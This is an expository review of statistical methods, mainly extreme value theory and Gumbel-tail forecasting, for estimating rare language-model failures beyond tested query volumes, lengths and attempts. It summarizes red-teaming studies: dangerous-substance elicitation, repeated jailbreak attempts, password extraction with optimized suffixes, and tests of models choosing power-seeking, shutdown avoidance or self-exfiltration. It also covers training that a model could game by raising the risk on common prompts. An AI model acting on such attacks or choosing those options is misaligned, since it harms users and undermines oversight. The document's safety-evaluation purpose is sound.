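# Extrapolating the failure tails of language models to untested context lengths, query volumes, tools and model sizes

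## The problem and the terms it needs

Developers test a language model on a limited set of inputs before releasing it. After release, people send it far more queries than the test contained, some of them much longer, and the developer may connect the model to new tools or replace it with a larger one. Safety training makes unwanted outputs rare but not impossible, so a failure that never appeared in testing can still occur in use. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that at the present scale of use this will happen regularly, even with events that testers have almost no chance of observing. Estimating the probability of such failures requires extrapolating from test results. Most of the mathematics for this comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values a quantity takes.

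Suppose a developer has tested a model on 1,000 prompts, each between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens long (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). The model accepts up to 256,000 tokens, and the developer must state its one-in-a-million failure risk at that length, meaning the risk on a query so bad that only one in a million is as bad or worse. The sample is about a thousand times too small to contain such a query even at the tested lengths, and its longest prompts are an eighth of the target length. The developer could fix the sample size by testing several million prompts at the old lengths, or fix the length by testing 1,000 prompts at 256,000 tokens, but neither test would fix both problems.

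The developer's question therefore joins two extrapolations. *Depth extrapolation* means estimating rarer events than the sample contains, under the same conditions. *Covariate extrapolation* means estimating failure under conditions where nobody has measured it. In *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) make the same distinction for prediction problems in general, between predictors more extreme than any in the training sample and quantiles of the response beyond the data. For very high quantiles, they review a family of methods that extrapolate in the response but only interpolate in the predictor. The developer could use such a method to estimate the one-in-a-million risk at 20,000 tokens, but would have no justification for using it at 256,000.

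A *covariate* is a measured test condition that failures may depend on, such as context length (the amount of text in the model's input), model size or the set of tools. The *observed range* is the set of covariate values at which failures were measured, here context lengths of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Pass or fail is too coarse a measure of risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the *elicitation probability*, which is the probability that one sampled output to a fixed query shows the unwanted behavior. A query that the model answers harmfully once in 500 times and otherwise refuses has an elicitation probability of 0.002. Each query has its own value, so a distribution of queries gives a distribution of elicitation probabilities. The *failure tail* is the upper end of that distribution, which contains the few most dangerous queries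 (or the most dangerous runs, when the model acts as an agent). Jones and colleagues write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. In this notation, the developer wants to know Q(1,000,000) at 256,000 tokens.

The average of the elicitation probabilities is the ordinary failure rate, and most published evidence on language model failures consists of these averages. Two models can have the same average and very different tails. If both average one failure in 10,000 queries, the first might have that same failure probability on every query, while the second fails every time on one query in 10,000 and never on the others. Anyone who finds such a query can make the second model fail at will.

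### More queries against changed conditions

*Query volume* is the number of different queries drawn from one distribution. Going from a thousand queries to a million doesn't change the distribution, so the developer moves along one fixed curve, from Q(1,000) to Q(1,000,000). Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they set aside a shift between the two as a different problem.

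Context length, tools and model size may change the curve itself. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) treats a tail probability as a property of the model and the prompt distribution together. Its measurements support this, because the estimated rates of runaway or endlessly repetitive output varied substantially across several artificial prompt distributions, as well as across models. This is evidence about tails, though for a fairly harmless kind of failure. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a measured harm rate also depends on the procedure for provoking failures, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, so changing any of these changes the rate even if the model stays the same.

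So the developer is asking about a point far out on a curve when nobody has measured any part of that curve. The tail at 256,000 tokens could be a shifted, stretched or bent version of the tail at shorter lengths, or it could include a kind of failure that short prompts never produce.

### Small rates, large volumes and clean test runs

The expected number of failures is the number of queries times the failure rate. At a rate of one in a million, ten million queries a day produce ten failures a day on average.

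*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) uses this product to convert test results into incidents per 100,000 queries. The test ran each of 90 safety benchmark prompts 100 times at the least random decoding setting. Counting only harmful content as a failure gave 5,361 incidents for the small open model Gemma 3N E4B and 1,262 for GPT-OSS-20B. Counting failures to refuse as well gave 19,504 and 1,715, which raised the ratio between the models from about four to about eleven on the same outputs. These are all average rates, measured on prompts much riskier than ordinary traffic.

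Broadwater offers the formula as a first approximation that assumes independent queries and fixed conditions. Of these, the expected number of failures requires only fixed conditions, because correlation makes failures arrive in bursts but doesn't change their mean. If the failure rate is different at 256,000 tokens, multiplying the old rate by a large query volume gives a number that looks precise but is wrong.

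The same product explains why tests miss rare failures. If one query in a million is of a certain kind, the expected number in a 1,000-prompt test is 0.001. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give a larger example in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. Suppose a chat model usually refuses some harmful request, but one prompt in every hundred million gets it to comply. A test of a million prompts will most likely include no such prompts, but ten billion deployment queries will include about a hundred.

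Suppose all the developer's runs were clean. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. Any higher rate would produce n clean runs less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is an upper limit at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for n above 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in some procedure.

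Kaur applies the rule to AI safety tests. If a model produces no harms in 520 prompts, the size of one widely used benchmark, its harm rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. With no harms in 2,100 prompts, the rate could still be as high as one in 701. The developer's 1,000 clean runs give a limit of 0.3%, and a limit of one in a million would require about three million clean runs. The rule bounds the average rate over the tested prompts but not Q(1,000,000).

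The limit can be too low even for the average failure rate. Test prompts are often variations on a limited number of templates, and variations on one template tend to pass or fail together. Kaur's correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the mean number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 294 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.3% to about 1%. Kaur calls this correction a heuristic and, for published figures, prefers an interval that models the dependence directly.

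The more serious restriction is that a clean result bounds the failure rate only for the distribution that the testers sampled. Kaur describes a model that fails only on a region of inputs that is very rare in the test but makes up almost all of deployment. Such a model can pass the test and then do badly in deployment without breaking any statistical rule. For example, a thousand clean runs at up to 32,000 tokens are compatible with a model that fails on every prompt of 256,000 tokens. That model may be implausible, but the reasons for thinking so have to come from outside the 1,000 runs.

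### The formula for a tail

To go deeper than the sample, an analyst needs a formula for the tail. The usual procedure is to pick a *threshold* u, a high level above which observations count as belonging to the tail, and to model only the amounts by which they exceed it. The standard approximation for those amounts is the *generalized Pareto distribution*, which Engelke and colleagues give in a form equivalent to:

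P(X > u + y | X > u) ≈ (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ), for y ≥ 0

X is the measure of risk, y the excess over the threshold, σ the scale parameter and γ the shape parameter. The probability is zero wherever the bracket would be negative.

For almost any familiar distribution, as the threshold rises, the distribution of the values above it comes to depend only on how the tail thins. Engelke and colleagues compare this simplification to the central limit theorem for averages. A limiting distribution must keep its form when the threshold is raised further. The generalized Pareto family is the limit because it has this property, with exceedances of a higher threshold following the same formula with the same shape parameter.

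The *scale parameter* σ sets how widely the exceedances spread. With a shape of zero, the formula reduces to exp(−y/σ). Raising σ from 1 to 2 then increases the share of exceedances that lie more than 3 units above the threshold from about 5% to about 22%.

The *shape parameter* γ sets how heavy the tail is. With σ = 1, one in 22,000 exceedances lies more than 10 units above the threshold when γ = 0 (an exponential tail), compared with one in 36 when γ = 0.5 (a heavy tail).

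When the shape γ is negative, the tail has a finite *endpoint*, a value it cannot exceed, at σ/|γ| above the threshold. With σ = 1 and γ = −0.25, the endpoint is 4 units above the threshold, and about 0.4% of exceedances pass 3 units.

The shape is the parameter that makes depth extrapolation hard. Take a threshold that 5% of queries exceed, set σ = 1, and solve the formula for the level that one query in n exceeds:

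| Shape γ | Excess at one query in 1,000 | Excess at one query in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| 0 | 3.9 | 10.8 |
| 0.2 | 5.9 | 38.5 |

The three tails differ by a factor of about two at the edge of the developer's sample, and by a factor of almost nine a thousand times deeper into the tail. The 1,000 prompts yield 50 exceedances of this threshold, too few to distinguish the three reliably, because the standard error of an estimated shape near zero is roughly 1/√50, or 0.14. A lower threshold would supply more exceedances, but the formula would fit them less well because it holds only far out in the tail.

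The result also depends on the scale used to measure risk. An elicitation probability cannot exceed 1, so on that scale the tail always has an endpoint and the shape is never positive. The *elicitation score*, defined as −log(−log p) for an elicitation probability p, has no upper limit. Probabilities of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.99 become scores of about −1.9, 0.4 and 4.6.

Extreme value theory also describes this tail through the distribution of the largest value among n queries. If S(x) is the share of queries with a risk above x and the queries are independent, the probability that none of the n exceeds x is about exp(−nS(x)). Replacing S(x) with the generalized Pareto tail gives the generalized extreme value distribution, exp{−(1 + γz)^(−1/γ)}, where z is x shifted and rescaled and γ is the same as before. At γ = 0 this becomes the Gumbel distribution, exp(−e^(−z)), and the exceedances are exponential,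 so log S(x) falls along a straight line as x grows. The Gumbel-tail method of Jones and colleagues fits that line to the highest elicitation scores and extends it.

Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions behind the extended line, either of which can fail even when every covariate is held fixed. The first is that the tail stays nearly straight all the way to the deployment depth. Pareto and bounded tails do not, and neither do Gaussian and lognormal tails, which belong to the Gumbel case in the limit but still bend at the depth of a real test. The second is that the sample includes the kinds of query that produce the highest risks in deployment. If one of these kinds is too rare to appear among the test prompts but common enough to appear after release, the line fits only the other kinds, and the forecast may be far too low.

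### Two meanings of "outside the data"

Engelke and colleagues distinguish two ways a point can lie outside the data. It can lie outside the support of the distribution that produced the sample, meaning that the distribution never generates such values. Or it can lie inside the support, but beyond the largest observed value or in a range with almost no observations.

Which of these holds for 256,000 tokens depends on how the developer obtained the 1,000 prompts. If the test generator capped prompts at 32,000 tokens, 256,000 is outside the support, and generating more prompts would never reach it. If the developer randomly sampled real traffic and the longest prompt happened to have 32,000 tokens, the same traffic contains longer ones, and a larger sample would eventually include some. The test reports could look identical in both cases, with the same prompt count, range of lengths and failures.

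The one-in-a-million risk at the tested lengths is outside the data only in the milder sense, because the distribution that produced the 1,000 prompts would produce such a query if sampled for long enough. Extreme value theory addresses this situation. In the setting that Engelke and colleagues adopt, training and test data share one distribution, and they study its far end. Extrapolating to a point outside the support requires a further assumption about how failures change with the covariate, for instance that the scale and shape of the tail follow a steady trend in context length. Data from the observed range can contradict such a trend, but they cannot establish that it continues to 256,000 tokens.

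## Forecasting from a small evaluation to a large number of queries

If the developer sets aside the 256,000-token question and asks only what failures to expect from a million queries at the lengths already tested, the problem is one of depth extrapolation alone. Jones and colleagues published the Gumbel-tail method for this in February 2025 and found that its forecasts were usually close. Schwarzer and Niekum tried it on other models in May 2026 and got forecasts that were far too low. Nearly all the evidence in both papers concerns failure tails rather than average failure rates.

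### From measured probabilities to a line

The developer begins by measuring the elicitation probability of every query in the evaluation. They can sample many outputs for each query and count the bad ones, but a hundred outputs are too few to measure a probability much below 0.01. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate small probabilities with less compute. Only if the behavior is a fixed piece of text, the developer can instead multiply the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token. This gives the probability of the whole text in a single pass through the model, even if that probability is one in a billion.

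Next, the developer converts each probability p to its elicitation score, ψ = −log(−log p), where log is the natural logarithm, then takes the ten highest scores and estimates how rare each one is. With m queries in the evaluation, the i-th highest score gets a survival probability of i/(m + 1), meaning that about this share of all queries should score higher. (Jones and colleagues don't state this rule, but Schwarzer and Niekum found that it matches their plot.) Ordinary least squares gives the line through the ten points:

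log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of queries with scores above ψ, and a is negative because higher scores are rarer. The last step is to extend the line to the rarity of interest and convert the score at that point back to a probability.

Ten points always cover a factor of ten in rarity. With 1,000 queries they run from about one in 100 to one in 1,000, and with 100 queries from about one in 10 to one in 100. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to 100,000 therefore extends the line by twice the length the data cover, and forecasting to a billion extends it by six times that length.

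Extreme value theory allows three kinds of limit, and Jones and colleagues argue by analogy for the Gumbel kind, which would put the points on a line. When language models are trained, the logarithm of the loss falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computation used. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst one is a crude form of search, and −log p has the same form as the training loss, so its logarithm might also fall in a straight line as the number of queries grows. This analogy is a reason to try the line, but it doesn't prove that the line holds. Jones and colleagues suggest that future forecasters check which of the three limits fits best.

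### The power law and what it assumes

Write Qψ(n) for the score that one query in n reaches or exceeds. The survival probability at that score is 1/n by definition, so the line gives

−log n = a·Qψ(n) + b

and therefore

Qψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Converting a score back to a probability gives −log Q(n) = exp(−Qψ(n)). With β = −1/a, which is positive, this becomes

−log Q(n) = e^(−βb) · n^(−β).

So −log Q(n) follows a power law in n. Each tenfold increase in query volume multiplies it by the same factor, 10^(−β).

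Jones and colleagues write the solved formula with log n − b where it should have log n + b, although the equation just before it is correct. Schwarzer and Niekum give the formula with the correct sign.

For an example, take an evaluation in which −log p is 10 for the top 1 in 100 queries and 7 for the top 1 in 1,000. Each factor of ten then multiplies −log p by 0.7:

| One query in | −log Q(n) | Q(n) |
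|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.000045 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.0009 |
| 100,000 | 3.43 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.40 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

In this evaluation, the worst of 1,000 queries fails less than once in a thousand attempts, while the worst of a billion would fail almost half the time. The line's constants are a ≈ −6.5 and b ≈ −19.5. Putting them into the formula as printed gives a probability of 0.98 for the top 1 in 100, instead of 0.000045.

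The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the points. If the measured probability at one in 1,000 were off by a factor of 1.65 in either direction, −log p would be 6.5 or 7.5. The forecast would then be 0.06 or 0.015 for 100,000 queries, and 0.61 or 0.26 for a billion. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a fit to ten points depends heavily on which queries are in the evaluation. They also write that forecasting for billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on their plot. That seems too optimistic for a line fitted to points that span one factor of ten.

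The power law also assumes, without evidence from the data, that with enough queries someone will find one that makes the model fail every time. Since n^(−β) shrinks to zero as n grows, Q(n) tends to 1, and the formula can't represent a lower ceiling. The assumption may be true for some systems. But if no query could get a model to comply more than one time in five, for instance because an independent filter catches the rest, then every forecast beyond about 13 million queries, where the line in the example crosses 0.2, would be too high.

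Schwarzer and Niekum may have seen this kind of error on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They fitted the line to 5,000 conversations and checked it against 50,000. Forecasts of the highest toxicity score and the longest response were too high on average. The toxicity forecast was about what a straight tail would reach with twelve times as many conversations, and the length forecast was about what it would reach with six times as many. Both measures appeared to have an upper limit that the largest values in the bigger set came close to. Schwarzer and Niekum consider this a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the high forecasts, and part of the excess comes from the fitting procedure.

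### Three quantities to forecast

Jones and colleagues use the extended line to forecast three quantities. *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, and its forecast is Q(n). In the example, the forecast for 100,000 queries is 0.03.

*Behavior frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen level τ. These queries cause the behavior routinely, not just in an unlucky sample. To forecast the frequency, the developer finds the n at which Q(n) equals τ and takes 1/n. In the example, setting τ to 0.5 gives a frequency of about one query in three billion.

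*Aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one failure when the model produces a single output for each of n queries:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities of the individual queries. Jones and colleagues forecast this quantity by simulation, drawing n probabilities at random. They take the common ones from the evaluation data and the rare ones, beyond the top 1 in m, from the extended line.

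Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. In the example, under the extended curve, the top 1% of queries alone contribute about 5.5 failures per million queries. A deployment of 100,000 queries would therefore have about a 42% chance of producing at least one failure, although the worst query among them would typically fail only 3% of the time. Aggregate risk is the closest of the three targets to an ordinary average rate, because for small probabilities it depends mainly on the mean.

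### Tests on requests for dangerous information

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues tried to forecast when a model would give out information about 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each substance, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had tuned to be helpful without safety restrictions write 100,000 queries. They discarded queries that already contained the key piece of the answer, since a real attacker wouldn't have it. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, which are the versions before they were trained to be assistants.

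In most of the tests, the elicitation probability was the probability of one specific sentence containing the dangerous information, or of a single keyword within that sentence. Calculating this took little compute, even for very large numbers of queries. But it excludes every other wording of the same answer, so the probabilities are lower than a real attacker's chance of success.

The experimenters split the queries into separate evaluation and deployment sets. They made each forecast from 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries and checked it on 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries. They compared the Gumbel-tail method with a *log-normal baseline*, which fits a normal distribution to all the elicitation scores in the evaluation set and computes the expected maximum of n draws from it. (If the scores are normal, −log p is log-normal.) The baseline thus extrapolates from typical queries, whereas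 the Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten worst.

The average absolute errors, in orders of magnitude, were:

| Target | Queries in evaluation | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 100 to 1,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 100 to 1,000 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, so the typical forecast of worst-query risk was imprecise. Increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 queries lowered the average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude. It lowered the baseline's average error by only 0.08, because additional typical queries add little information about the worst ones.

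The baseline did worst on behavior frequency because Q(n) is so flat that a small change in the level of risk corresponds to a very large change in n. A moderate underestimate of the tail therefore becomes an enormous underestimate of how often dangerous queries occur. Averaging the logarithms of the forecasts from many random evaluation sets halved the Gumbel-tail method's error on this target. This suggests that much of the error came from chance in which queries were sampled, which a developer with a single evaluation set can't average out.

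Jones and colleagues give two figures for how often forecasts of worst-query risk came within a factor of ten of the truth. They report 72% alongside the results for all combinations of evaluation and deployment size, and 86% for only the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, a scope confirmed in Anthropic's summary of the work. Neither figure shows how far off the other forecasts were. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describe the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by more than three orders on average, since the accurate ones contribute at most one order each.

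Underestimates are the dangerous errors in a safety decision. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, while the baseline did so in 72%. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method was biased toward overestimating risk in this experiment. Its overestimates also tended to grow the further it extrapolated.

A smaller experiment tested a more realistic failure. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 complete outputs per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an output as harmful if the keyword appeared anywhere in it. They used only substances for which no early query had succeeded more than half the time. From evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst-query risk among 1,000 to 10,000 queries with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst query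 in deployment would match the worst one in the evaluation gave an error of 0.47. When the worst-query risk rose from below 0.5 in the evaluation to above 0.5 in deployment, the forecast was also above 0.5 in 75% of cases. These results are much better than those of the main experiment, but the extrapolations were shorter and the probabilities larger, which makes large errors in orders of magnitude less likely.

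The forecasts can also help testers decide where to spend a budget. Jones and colleagues considered a tester who wants the single most effective query and can generate either many queries with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. Following the forecasts led to the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. The forecasts' success rate was 79% when the two options differed by more than two orders of magnitude.

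### Tests on misaligned choices

Jones and colleagues then applied the method to a failure that can occur without an attacker. Developers often give a model a system prompt, a standing instruction that sets its role and manner, and some system prompts may make bad choices more likely. They generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. With each prompt, they asked the newer release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown, or copying itself out of its developer's control. Here the system prompt replaces the query, and the elicitation probability is the probability that the model chooses the misaligned option.

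On individual questions, the average error in the worst-case probability was 0.05 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.12 for the baseline. But on many questions, some system prompts in the evaluation had already made the misaligned option the more likely one, which left little to forecast. On questions where no prompt had done this, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the Gumbel-tail method's advantage was much smaller. When the experimenters combined the answers to ten questions about the same kind of behavior, the baseline's average error was slightly lower (0.06 against 0.07), but the baseline underestimated far more often.

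When forecasting behavior frequency, or how rare the bad system prompts are, the Gumbel-tail method was off by about one order of magnitude and the baseline by about four. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not predict what it would do in an open-ended situation.

All these models date from 2024 and are several generations old. In every test, the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same generator with the same instructions, whereas real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. The experiments show how well the line extends to more queries of the same kind, with up to about a thousand deployment queries for each evaluation query.

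### Eleven models with forecasts that were too low

Schwarzer and Niekum applied the same forecast to eleven openly available models, six from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and five from Google's Gemma 3 family, without any further training. The queries were 85,601 distinct English prompts labeled toxic in the WildChat dataset. The elicitation probability was the probability that the model's reply begins with an offensive word from a fixed list. For each model, they drew 44 prompts at random, fitted the line to the ten highest scores, and compared the forecast with the worst prompt in a larger random draw. They repeated this 200 times for each of several deployment sizes.

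For every model, the median forecast was too low at one or more of the deployment sizes. These are the factors by which the actual worst probability exceeded the forecast, at the size where each model's forecast did worst:

| Qwen3 parameters | Factor | Gemma 3 parameters | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8 | 270 million | 55 |
| 1.7 billion | 46 | 1 billion | 5 |
| 4 billion | 26 | 4 billion | 34 |
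| 8 billion | 26 | 12 billion | 160 |
| 14 billion | 28 | 27 billion | 246 |
| 32 billion | 19 | | |

The factors don't rise or fall steadily with model size in either family. The largest Gemma model has the worst forecast, and the second smallest has the best. The table can't be used to rank the models because their deployment sizes differ. Even if the deployment sizes matched, one behavior on one dataset could not establish a general trend.

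This seems to contradict Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were more often too high than too low, but the settings differ. An evaluation of 44 prompts is less than half the size of their smallest, and its ten highest scores are nearly a quarter of the sample, so the line runs through fairly ordinary prompts. The factors in the table also come from the deployment size at which each forecast was least accurate, while Jones and colleagues averaged over all sizes. Even so, the errors are similar in size. A factor of 246 is 2.4 orders of magnitude, and their average errors with 100 evaluation queries were about two orders of magnitude.

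The most plausible explanation for the direction of the errors is the variety of the prompts. In the earlier experiment, one model generated each set of queries from one instruction about one substance. Toxic prompts from real users have many authors and purposes, and a few may be of kinds that a sample of 44 would probably miss.

Sample size also seems to matter. In a separate analysis of a slightly larger set of WildChat prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast a nearly identical offensive-word score for the smallest Qwen3 model. Each forecast was for ten times as many prompts as they had used for the fit. The average forecast was too low when they fitted 1,000 prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. Forecasts for the same model and behavior can therefore err in either direction, depending on which part of the tail the ten points come from.

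So the two papers' measurements don't conflict, but they weaken any general claim that the method is cautious. A developer who evaluates on mixed real traffic has more reason to expect the errors reported in the second paper than those in the first.

### How a hidden group of queries breaks the line

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the forecast's error to several causes, including sampling noise, which affects every model. The method assigns the highest of 44 scores a rarity of one in 45, but its true rarity varies from sample to sample and on average lies deeper in the tail. This tends to make the fitted line climb too fast. Even on a perfectly straight tail, with 44 prompts to fit and 891 to forecast, the average forecast equals the expected maximum of about 2.7 times that many prompts. This bias may partly explain the caution that Jones and colleagues observed. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections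 that remove the bias, but no correction removes the forecast's variation from sample to sample.

The tail may also bend, which makes the forecast too high if the scores rise more slowly with rarity than a straight line, and too low if they rise faster. Fitting more than ten points reduces the noise but increases the error from a bend, because the line then covers a longer stretch of the curve.

The most dangerous error comes from a group of queries that the evaluation missed entirely. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of an unusual kind, such as a request in a rarely used encoding, and the model fails on 90% of these queries. The probability that an evaluation of 1,000 queries contains none of them is (1 − 0.0001)^1,000, or about 90%. A deployment of a million queries will contain about 100.

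If all the other queries follow the line in the worked example, then in nine evaluations out of ten the developer sees the same ten points as before and forecasts a worst-query risk of 0.09 for a million queries, when the true value is about 0.9. The forecast of behavior frequency is much further off. According to the line, one query in three billion has an elicitation probability above 0.5, but the true figure is one in 10,000, 300,000 times higher. The hidden group would add about 90 expected failures per million queries to the five or six from all the others.

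The developer could not have detected the group from the ten points, because none of them came from it. The points might even lie on a perfectly straight line. One evaluation in ten does contain a query from the group, but its forecast is wrong in the other direction, because a single such query among 1,000 makes the group look ten times as common as it is. The developer would need about 30,000 queries to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the group.

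Schwarzer and Niekum give the general formula. If a group makes up a share ε of all queries, the probability that m evaluation queries miss it while N deployment queries include it is

(1 − ε)^m · [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

If a group is much rarer than one in N queries, the second factor is small and the group probably never appears in deployment. The first factor is small when the group is much more common than one in m, because it then probably appears in the evaluation. The dangerous groups have frequencies between these two, and the range widens as the deployment grows. The formula also applies when the distribution of queries changes. If a group is present in deployment but absent from the evaluation distribution, ε is zero in the first factor, and the evaluation is certain to miss the group.

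### Training a model to suit the forecast

If a model's behavior on common queries carries no information about its behavior on rare ones, a better way of fitting the line won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They fine-tune it (train it further) so that its worst failures fall where the line predicts.

At each training step, the procedure randomly splits a large set of prompts into a small fit set and a large deployment set. It draws the line through the highest scores in the fit set, measures how far the highest scores in the deployment set lie from it, and adjusts the model to reduce the squared error. The model could also reduce this error by becoming riskier on common prompts, which would raise the line toward the scores of the rare failures. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained on a single fixed split without protection against this, the highest leak probability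 in a password test rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore discards any part of an adjustment that would directly raise a prompt's risk score.

In the password test, a system prompt gives the smallest Qwen3 model a secret word and instructs the model not to reveal it, and user prompts try to extract the word. About 0.3% of the user prompts carry suffixes that a program optimized against the model. These prompts are a hidden group by design, because a fit set of 44 prompts usually contains none of them and a deployment set of 891 usually contains at least one. On passwords not used in training, the method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model directly to leak less cut the error by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.

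The results on real prompts are more modest. In the first attempt on toxic WildChat prompts, the forecasts improved, but the models mostly produced asterisks instead of usable answers. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count those runs as evidence for the method. A gentler version, which limits how far the risk scores can move, used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050. It reduced the squared error by a factor of about 3 overall and improved the forecast on 33 of 40 withheld sets of prompts. The models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

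Training on a risk score can also make the score a worse measure of risk. A model might learn to leak the password later in its reply, which a score based on the first token wouldn't detect. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained version in none.

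The method still requires knowing what deployment will contain. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the fit sets only from the mildest family of password attacks and the deployment sets from the others, the untrained model's squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training under the same mismatch reduced the error by a factor of about 59, but required samples of the harsher attacks. They tested the method only on kinds of prompts included in the training.

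## Forecasting from a few attempts per prompt to many

An attacker can resend a prompt that the model has refused, and a later attempt may succeed. To forecast this risk, a tester keeps the set of prompts fixed and lets the number of *attempts per prompt*, k, grow.

Let p_i be the elicitation probability of prompt i. If the attempts are independent, the prompt gets through k of them without a failure with probability (1 − p_i)^k. Averaging this over the prompts gives

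R(k) = E[(1 − p)^k],

the expected share of prompts that survive k attempts. The remaining share, 1 − R(k), fails at least once. Researchers call it the attack success rate when the attempts aim at harmful outputs, and pass@k when they aim at solving a task. It is an average over prompts, so the evidence in this section concerns average rates and not the failure tail. When k is large, it depends mostly on prompts with very small elicitation probabilities, whereas the Gumbel-tail method uses only the largest.

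### Exponential for one prompt, a power law on average

For a single prompt, the probability of surviving k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which is close to e^(−pk), so it falls exponentially with k. A prompt with p = 0.01 has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

If p instead varies across prompts, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, then R(k) = 1/(k + 1), so about 1% of prompts survive 100 attempts and 0.1% survive 1,000. That is a tenfold drop, compared with a drop of more than 8,000-fold for the single prompt. The vulnerable prompts fail early, and most of those left after k attempts have a p below or not far above 1/k.

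Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when this happens in general. Suppose the density of p near zero is close to C·p^(α−1), for some positive constants C and α. For large k, only small values of p contribute to R(k), so

R(k) ≈ ∫ e^(−kp) · C·p^(α−1) dp = C·Γ(α)·k^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function. The average therefore follows a power law with exponent α, even though every prompt in it follows an exponential. Under mild regularity conditions the converse also holds, and a power law in k implies a density of this form near zero. With α = 1 the density is flat near zero, as in the uniform example. With α = 0.5 it rises steeply toward zero, and ten times as many attempts cut the survivors only by a factor of about three.

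Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on recorded attacks against Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B. The attacks repeated 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts, with random changes at each attempt. For each prompt, the results followed an exponential. Averaged over prompts, they followed a power law for every system except Llama 3 8B, whose attack success rate rose faster than any power law allows. The attacks on that model succeeded for all 159 prompts within the number of attempts allowed, so there were no very resistant prompts to slow the rise in the average.

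Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that power laws are common in published results partly because benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulties, and partly because researchers prefer to publish striking patterns. Neither is a reason to expect power laws in ordinary traffic.

### The beta-binomial forecast

The exponent depends on the density of p near zero, which can't be measured with only a few attempts per prompt. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) instead assume that p follows a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1). The parameters α and β are positive and have to be estimated, and α again controls the density near zero.

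If a tester makes b attempts on a prompt, the probability of exactly s failures is then

C(b, s) · B(s + α, b − s + β) / B(α, β),

where C(b, s) is the number of ways to choose s attempts out of b, and B is the beta function. Multiplying these probabilities over all prompts gives the likelihood of the whole test, and the fit consists of finding the α and β that make it largest. The forecast follows directly:

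R(k) = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β).

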